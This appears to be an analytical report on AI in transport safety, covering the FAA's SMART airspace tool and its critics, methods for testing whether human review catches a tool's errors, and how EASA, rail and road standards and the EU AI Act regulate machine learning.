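Air Space Intelligence, which already sells similar software to airlines, built SMART under a 12-year contract worth nearly $876 million, according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*. ExecutiveGov's *FAA Launches AI-Supported SMART Airspace Planning Tool* reports that the contract also pays for a second platform, which will support the FAA's national command centre. SMART itself therefore probably costs less than the full $876 million.

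FedScoop says the tool is meant to reduce delays and cancellations, not to improve safety. FAA staff review every recommendation, and managers at local facilities can reject its scheduling suggestions. In KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*, the developer's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, says "the machine never makes a decision" and that controllers still keep aircraft apart.

Don Beyer, whose congressional district includes Reagan National, called SMART an "unproven AI air traffic control system" and asked the FAA to suspend it. According to Common Dreams' *'FAA Should Not Use My Constituents as Guinea Pigs'*, he said he had learned that controllers had no say in its design and no training before the launch. WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) reports that the controllers' union said it had not taken part in the design, testing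 or implementation, and so could not judge the effect on its members. The FAA may still have tested SMART without the union.

A bad traffic plan can make a controller's job harder, even though Buckendorf is right that planning traffic is different from separating it, a distinction Beyer's description blurs. Suppose a sector can handle 40 flights an hour. SMART predicts 28 and suggests sending 12 more through it to avoid a storm. If the storm then moves and six unexpected flights arrive, the controller has 46. Each of the 12 changes may have looked sensible to the person who approved it, because the problem was the total.

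*Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) reports that a conversation with the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, eased some of Beyer's worries in early October. He still joined more than two dozen House Democrats in asking for a pause. According to FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*, most Democrats on the House transportation committee also asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine how the FAA had managed the safety risks and what performance measures it used.

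In November, the FAA extended SMART to all 22 centres that control en-route traffic across the country (Pope, 2026, *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool to all 22 US en route centers*). Later that week, a communications outage stopped flights nationwide. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy denied that SMART had caused it (Nelson, *The FAA Expanded Its AI Air Traffic Tool to All 22 Centers*).

### A 96% confidence level

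In May 2026, Bedford said that three companies had built digital twins of American airspace that represented how it works at "about a 96% confidence level", according to CAPA's *US FAA Administrator* (2026). The FAA had not yet chosen a developer.

The figure means little without a definition. It could be the share of flights whose arrival time the twin predicted to within some margin, or the share of hours in which it predicted the right number of aircraft in a sector. It also does not show whether the errors were concentrated around storms, when traffic managers most need the prediction.

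The FAA could produce much better evidence from its records. It could run SMART on the data available on the mornings of past quiet and stormy days, compare the forecasts with what happened, and publish the results separately for each type of day. It could also compare delays at centres before and after they began using the tool, allowing for the weather, and report how often local managers rejected a suggestion and why. It can no longer compare centres with and without SMART, as a staged expansion would have allowed, because all 22 now use it.

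### Does human approval catch mistakes?

The FAA's main reassurance is that people make the decisions. That is a claim about how people behave when they use the tool, and testers can check it. If a tool gives a harmful suggestion with probability e, and the person rejects it with probability c, harmful suggestions get through at a rate of

e × (1 − c).

Bad suggestions are harder to reject when they look plausible. For example, a route might avoid the storm on the screen but depend on an outdated flight plan. The controller may also see only the tool's prediction and have no separate way to check it.

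Testers can measure c by inserting wrong suggestions into simulated shifts. To show with 95% confidence that controllers catch at least 95% of wrong suggestions, testers would need to insert 59 and see every one caught. If 1% of suggestions are wrong and controllers review 20 suggestions an hour, that takes about 295 hours. Raising the share of wrong suggestions to 10% would cut the time to about 30 hours, but controllers would soon learn to distrust the tool and would check it more carefully than they would at work. The tests should also record how often controllers reject good suggestions, since a controller who rejects every suggestion would catch all the wrong ones.

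Time pressure matters more for tools that help to separate aircraft. *Insights into Conflict Detection and Resolution Integration in AI-Enhanced Air Traffic Control* (Pérez-Castán, Albalá Pedrera and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool, from the European AWARE project. Conventional software finds conflicts up to 15 minutes ahead and works out manoeuvres, which an AI assistant passes on to the controller. In advisory mode, the controller decides what to do and gives the instruction. In execution mode, the assistant announces a manoeuvre, waits for a period initially set to 30 seconds, then carries it out itself.

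The software tests each manoeuvre as if it began immediately, after 15 seconds and after 30 seconds, and counts it as free of conflicts only if all three are safe. This is a sensible guard against a slow response. Two aircraft flying towards each other at 480 knots each get eight nautical miles closer in 30 seconds, so a manoeuvre that would be safe if begun immediately may be unsafe by then.

In the description of execution mode, the assistant acts after the notice period, but the controller must also accept or reject the manoeuvre. It is unclear what the assistant does if the controller is busy with another aircraft and does neither. Acting would treat silence as approval, even though the controller formally remains responsible, while doing nothing could leave a conflict unresolved. Testers should try both behaviours with controllers who are already busy, and vary the notice period to find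 out when controllers stop checking properly.

Asking experts to judge a tool's output at leisure is not enough to validate it. In *Graph-based Complexity Forecasts in UK En Route Airspace Using Relevant Aircraft Interactions* (2026), Bluebird researchers asked controllers to assess a program that identifies which aircraft affect one another. The final survey used 50 still samples of traffic. Such a survey can show whether the program chooses the right aircraft, but not whether a controller would notice a wrong choice while talking to pilots.

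A tool can also stop working. Suppose a controller can handle 14 aircraft alone and 20 with an AI assistant. If the assistant fails when the sector is full, the controller is left with six more aircraft in the air than they can handle. The British flight-plan failure of 2023 caused a similar problem because staff processed plans much more slowly by hand. A useful test would switch off the assistant without warning during a busy simulated shift, then measure how long the controller takes to identify every conflict and whether any aircraft get too close. Until controllers pass that test at the higher traffic level, managers should limit traffic to what controllers can handle without the tool.

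## What regulators ask to see: aviation, rail and road

The FAA put SMART into service without publishing much evidence of how well it performs. EASA, the European aviation regulator, has set out in advance what it expects from developers of machine-learning systems, although most of this is still guidance or proposals.

### Guidance, a proposal and an unfinished standard

EASA's main document is a March 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. EASA does not present the paper as definitive or promise approval to developers who follow it. But EASA can cite the paper in the conditions for a particular certification project, so a developer may have to meet its objectives before they become law.

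The concept paper covers models that learn from data and stop learning before approval. In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed a new version that adds reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), symbolic AI, and systems that work with little or no human involvement. Comments were due by 12 August.

EASA began formal rulemaking with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025. The notice contains general specifications for trustworthy AI. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reports that the public had three months to comment. Unmanned Airspace reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, is meant to connect these specifications to the rules for each part of aviation. In September 2026, EASA still described NPA 2025-07 as a proposal.

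Developers also need methods for meeting EASA's objectives. Many of these methods should come from ARP6983/ED-324, a joint standard by the engineering body SAE and the European aviation standards organisation EUROCAE. The standard was still in preparation when EASA wrote its 2024 concept paper, and the agency's September 2026 overview of its AI work does not mention a published version.

### What the evidence has to cover

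EASA first asks how much authority the system has. At Level 1, it informs or advises a person who makes the decisions. At Level 2, it can decide and act, but a person can always intervene. At Level 3, a person can override it only in some cases or is not involved at all.

EASA also wants more evidence where a failure could do more harm. Airborne software has assurance levels from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. Air traffic software has a similar scale from 1 to 4. For now, EASA will not accept learned components at levels A or B, or at air traffic levels 1 or 2. Collision avoidance software on airliners is usually level B, so a neural network that replaced the ACAS X table would probably not qualify yet.

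The developer has to declare the conditions in which the whole system will operate, which EASA calls the operational domain, and a more detailed operational design domain (ODD) for the learned component. Some limits depend on others, such as the climb rates expected at each altitude. The scenarios must include degraded modes, in which the system does not perform as it should. The training and test data have to represent the whole domain.

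Inputs from outside the domain will still arrive, for example because a sensor fails or traffic changes. EASA expects the system to detect them and remain safe. Detecting them is fairly simple when the input is a few numbers, such as height and speed, but much harder when it is a camera image.

A model usually performs worse on new data than on the data it learned from. The difference is the generalisation gap:

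error on new data = error on training data + generalisation gap.

If a model is wrong on 0.4% of its training examples, and the developer can show that its error rate on new data is at most 0.3 percentage points higher, the safety calculation should use an error rate of 0.7%. EASA points out that such figures are averages and asks developers to look for parts of the operating domain where errors cluster, then restrict the system's use there or add other protection.

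Aviation engineers don't normally assign a failure probability to software and instead rely on careful development to keep errors out. But if the safety assessment of a learned component needs numbers, EASA wants the performance results to give a cautious estimate of how often each type of failure will occur. It acknowledges that connecting performance results to failure rates is difficult and needs more research.

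EASA names three kinds of security attack. In an evasion attack, the attacker makes small changes to an input that cause a large error. In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters data to change how the model behaves. In an oracle attack, the attacker sends the model many inputs and studies the outputs, often to prepare one of the other attacks. No known defence works in every case, so EASA also wants systems to fail safely under attacks that nobody foresaw.

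After approval, the developer has to keep checking that the assumptions behind the design are still true. That means deciding in advance which data to record, what to measure and over what period, and which results should trigger an investigation.

### A sample submission

Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a presentation by an agency representative, lists conflict detection among the uses of AI. Suppose a developer wants approval for an aid that highlights pairs of aircraft likely to come too close within ten minutes. A neural network, trained on past flights, predicts how fast each aircraft will climb or descend. The table applies EASA's objectives to this imaginary aid.

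| Item | What the developer would submit | Does it test edge cases? |
|---|---|---|
| Use and users | Which controllers use the aid, for what tasks, in normal and degraded operation | No, but it lists degraded modes to test |
| AI level | Level 1A, because the aid only highlights conflicts | No |
| Operational domain | Limits on airspace, altitude, aircraft type, weather and data quality | No, but it shows where the edges are |
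| Safety assessment | Effects of missed, late and false alerts and of a frozen display | Partly |
| Data | Sources, labels and the number of examples for each combination of conditions | Partly, by showing which rare combinations are missing |
| Performance | Missed conflicts and false alerts on new traffic, with separate results for each condition | Yes |
| Robustness | Results with noisy radar, missing heights and late or wrong flight plans | Yes |
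| Inputs outside the domain | Trials with unfamiliar aircraft and weather, to check that the aid warns controllers and withdraws | Yes |
| Security | Trials with false aircraft, altered training data and repeated probing | Yes |
| Controllers | Simulated shifts with wrong alerts, missed conflicts and sudden loss of the aid | Yes |
| Ethics | Use of personal data and other effects on people | No |
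| Monitoring | Data to record and thresholds for investigation | No, but it may reveal new edge cases in service |

EASA leaves most of the numbers to the developer, who has to choose and justify them. Suppose the developer divides altitude, climb rate, wind, traffic density and aircraft type into four groups each, which makes 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. To show with 95% confidence that the aid misses fewer than 1% of conflicts in every combination, it would have to detect all of about 300 conflicts in each, or roughly 307,000 in total. Some combinations are impossible, and others may be too rare to appear in the records. The developer could simulate the rare ones or exclude them from the domain. If they are excluded, the aid would have to recognise them when they occur and withdraw.

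Separate results for each condition would show whether the miss rate was high in storms even though the overall figure was good. If it was, the developer could switch the aid off in storms, but that may be when controllers need it most.

The trials with controllers also affect how much other evidence the developer needs. If controllers would notice almost every conflict that the aid missed, a missed alert is less dangerous, and the aid may qualify for a less strict assurance level. Developers therefore have an incentive to be optimistic about how many missed conflicts controllers would notice. EASA warns that having a person "in the loop" is not enough and suggests that authorities ask whether the person's role is realistic in abnormal operations. The simulated shifts with missed conflicts would help answer that question for this aid.

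The developer still has to decide which abnormal situations to test. In *HUCAN*, a European research project on certifying automation in air traffic management, Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues suggest first listing everything that could vary, including ordinary sensor errors, reaction times, system failures and extreme weather. The developer then builds scenarios in which several of these combine to cause harm. For the conflict-detection aid, one scenario might combine a storm, late flight plan data and a controller who has just taken over the sector.

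### Objections from pilots and industry

In *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation* (December 2025), the European and international pilots' associations, ECA and IFALPA, say they want AI on the flight deck only to present options, each with an explanation and a level of confidence. They also want pilots to be able to override any automation that relies on AI. This position conflicts with Level 2, in which the system can make some decisions itself.

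They also argue that regulators should certify AI to the same standard as any other aviation system, which in their view rules out "black boxes" whose decisions nobody can understand or trace. They worry that a system may stop responding at the limits of its domain or invent an answer without telling the pilot.

In Halldale's article *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says the proposal initially limits how critical AI systems can be and does not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in service. EASA says the proposal also deals with inputs from outside the domain and helps users understand a system's limits so that they can intervene.

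These measures address much of the pilots' concern about failures at the edge of the domain, provided the system can recognise that edge. They do not meet the demand for traceable decisions, which would exclude most neural networks from safety-related work. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues support the pilots' position on technical grounds, pointing out that explanations of a complex model only approximate its reasoning and that the only safe option at present is a model simple enough to understand directly. But regulators have already approved ACAS Xa, mainly on the basis of how engineers produced and tested it, even though its table of numbers is also hard to read.

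*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) says that EASA gives only limited guidance on how to turn assumptions about a system's operation into requirements for the neural network and its data. Lanzi and colleagues say that there is no standard method for fitting certification into development step by step, and that developers who leave certification until late may have to redesign the system. EASA expected its research programme, early certification projects and the joint SAE and EUROCAE standard to supply the missing methods.

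Companies interviewed by Halldale are less critical. The training company CAE says the proposal supports the adoption of AI. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flying school FTE Jerez, says EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 systems before 2035, so he advises training schools to concentrate on Level 1.

EASA may also relax one of its limits. Its 2024 concept paper did not allow developers to lower the assurance level of any part of a learned component. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned essay on the opening chapters of the proposed new version, a system that demonstrably makes flying safer overall could qualify for a level one step lower. This would not apply to functions whose failure could be catastrophic. The change is reasonable, because delaying a useful warning system also leads to deaths. However, regulators could end up requiring less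 evidence about rare conditions because of a benefit claimed for average ones.

### Rail: strict targets, little guidance on learning

Railway developers in Europe work mainly with three standards. EN 50126 covers safety and reliability throughout a system's life, EN 50716 covers software development, and EN 50129 sets out what the safety case for a signalling system must contain. The safety case must include evidence that the system remains safe under component faults and outside influences such as extreme temperatures and electrical interference. These requirements work well for an interlocking, but they do not specify how many foggy images a developer should use to test a learned obstacle detector.

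ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, gives guidance on using AI in safety-related systems in any industry. It divides the work into collecting data, learning from them and producing an output. It discusses changes in data and malicious inputs, and recommends safeguards around the model, robust training and monitoring in service. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues report that its more detailed successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is still in development. In their view, laws and standards do not yet give clear instructions for AI in safety-critical railway functions.

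DIN DKE SPEC 99004, the ODD specification from the safe.trAIn project, also helps developers decide how a system will detect that it has left its ODD. Engineers may have to revise the ODD each time they retrain a model on new conditions, which Lefebvre Renard and colleagues describe as slow and expensive. An operator might therefore put off retraining even after its monitors detect that conditions have changed.

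### Road: unknown dangers and fixed tests

ISO 21448 is a standard for carmakers that covers hazards that arise even when every part of a car works as designed. For example, a camera may miss a pedestrian because the sun is low. The standard's term for a cause like the low sun is "triggering condition". It also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver relying too much on an assistance system.

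ISO 21448 divides scenarios into four groups according to whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Engineers make the known hazardous scenarios safer by improving the car or restricting its use. They look for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and driving. Suppose they find 50 new hazardous scenarios in the first 100,000 km of varied driving, 20 in the next 100,000 and 5 in the next. The decline suggests that fewer are left, but only for the kinds of road and weather they have tried.

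ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this approach to AI components and their training data. The American standard UL 4600 requires a safety case and lists many hazards for developers to consider. Neither sets a general pass mark. The lists make it harder to overlook a known hazard, but a developer can satisfy them with a weak argument if the assessor accepts it.

United Nations vehicle rules, which many countries outside the United States apply, are more specific. UN Regulation 157 covers cars that drive themselves in a motorway lane. Its track tests include a blocked lane and another car cutting in, and the testers can vary details such as speed. The manufacturer must also have a way to detect conditions that shorten the sensors' range and compensate for them, for example by slowing the car. UN Regulation 155 covers cyberattacks, including false satellite navigation signals.

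| Guidance or rule | Rare conditions | Attacks | Who chooses the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper | Degraded modes and inputs outside the domain | Evasion, poisoning and oracle attacks | Developer, subject to EASA's approval |
| EN 50126, EN 50129 and EN 50716 | Faults and outside influences | Mostly in separate standards | Developer, with independent assessment |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Changes in data and surroundings | Malicious inputs | Developer |
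| DIN DKE SPEC 99004 | Limits of the ODD, including weather | Not its main purpose | Developer |
| ISO 21448 | Triggering conditions and foreseeable misuse | In separate standards | Developer |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Gaps in data and errors by the model | Mostly in separate standards | Developer |
| UL 4600 | Long lists of hazards | Requires a security plan | Developer, with independent assessment |
| UN Regulation 157 | Low visibility, blocked lanes and cars cutting in | In UN Regulation 155 | Partly fixed by the rule |

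Most of these documents name rare conditions but let the developer decide how to test them. That is partly reasonable, because no single list would suit a motorway car, a freight train and a control room. Fixed tests, such as those in the American braking standard FMVSS 127, have their own weakness, because manufacturers can tune their cars to them. Regulators could combine the two by having the developer justify its own tests and then running some that the developer has not seen, as Project Bluebird did with its hidden exam exercises.

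### How the EU AI Act reaches transport

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024. Its requirements for high-risk systems cover risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act names data poisoning and inputs designed to make a model fail among the attacks that developers must guard against. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues expect many railway uses of AI to count as high-risk.

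However, these requirements mostly apply to aircraft, trains and cars only indirectly. Under the Act, the European Commission must take them into account when it writes new safety rules for each sector. Article 108 sets this duty for aircraft, drones and air traffic management, and EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response. The requirements have to reach rail through the rules that let trains run across borders, and cars through the approval rules for new models.

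AI that helps manage road traffic is an exception. If safety depends on it, the Act treats it as part of critical infrastructure and applies the high-risk requirements directly. A city could therefore have to meet these requirements for an AI system that controls its traffic lights, while the maker of a self-driving car waits for new vehicle rules.

An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's high-risk requirements, the National Law Review reported. They now apply from 2 December 2027 (originally August 2026) to uses listed in the Act, such as traffic management, and from 2 August 2028 (originally August 2027) to AI in regulated products.

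Neither new date applies directly to aircraft, trains or cars, because each sector's rules set their own deadlines. The developer of the conflict-detection aid would have to wait for EASA's second proposal. According to EASA's plan, this work may affect several sets of rules, including those on air traffic management, ground equipment and controllers' licences, so approval could involve controllers' training as well as the software's performance.
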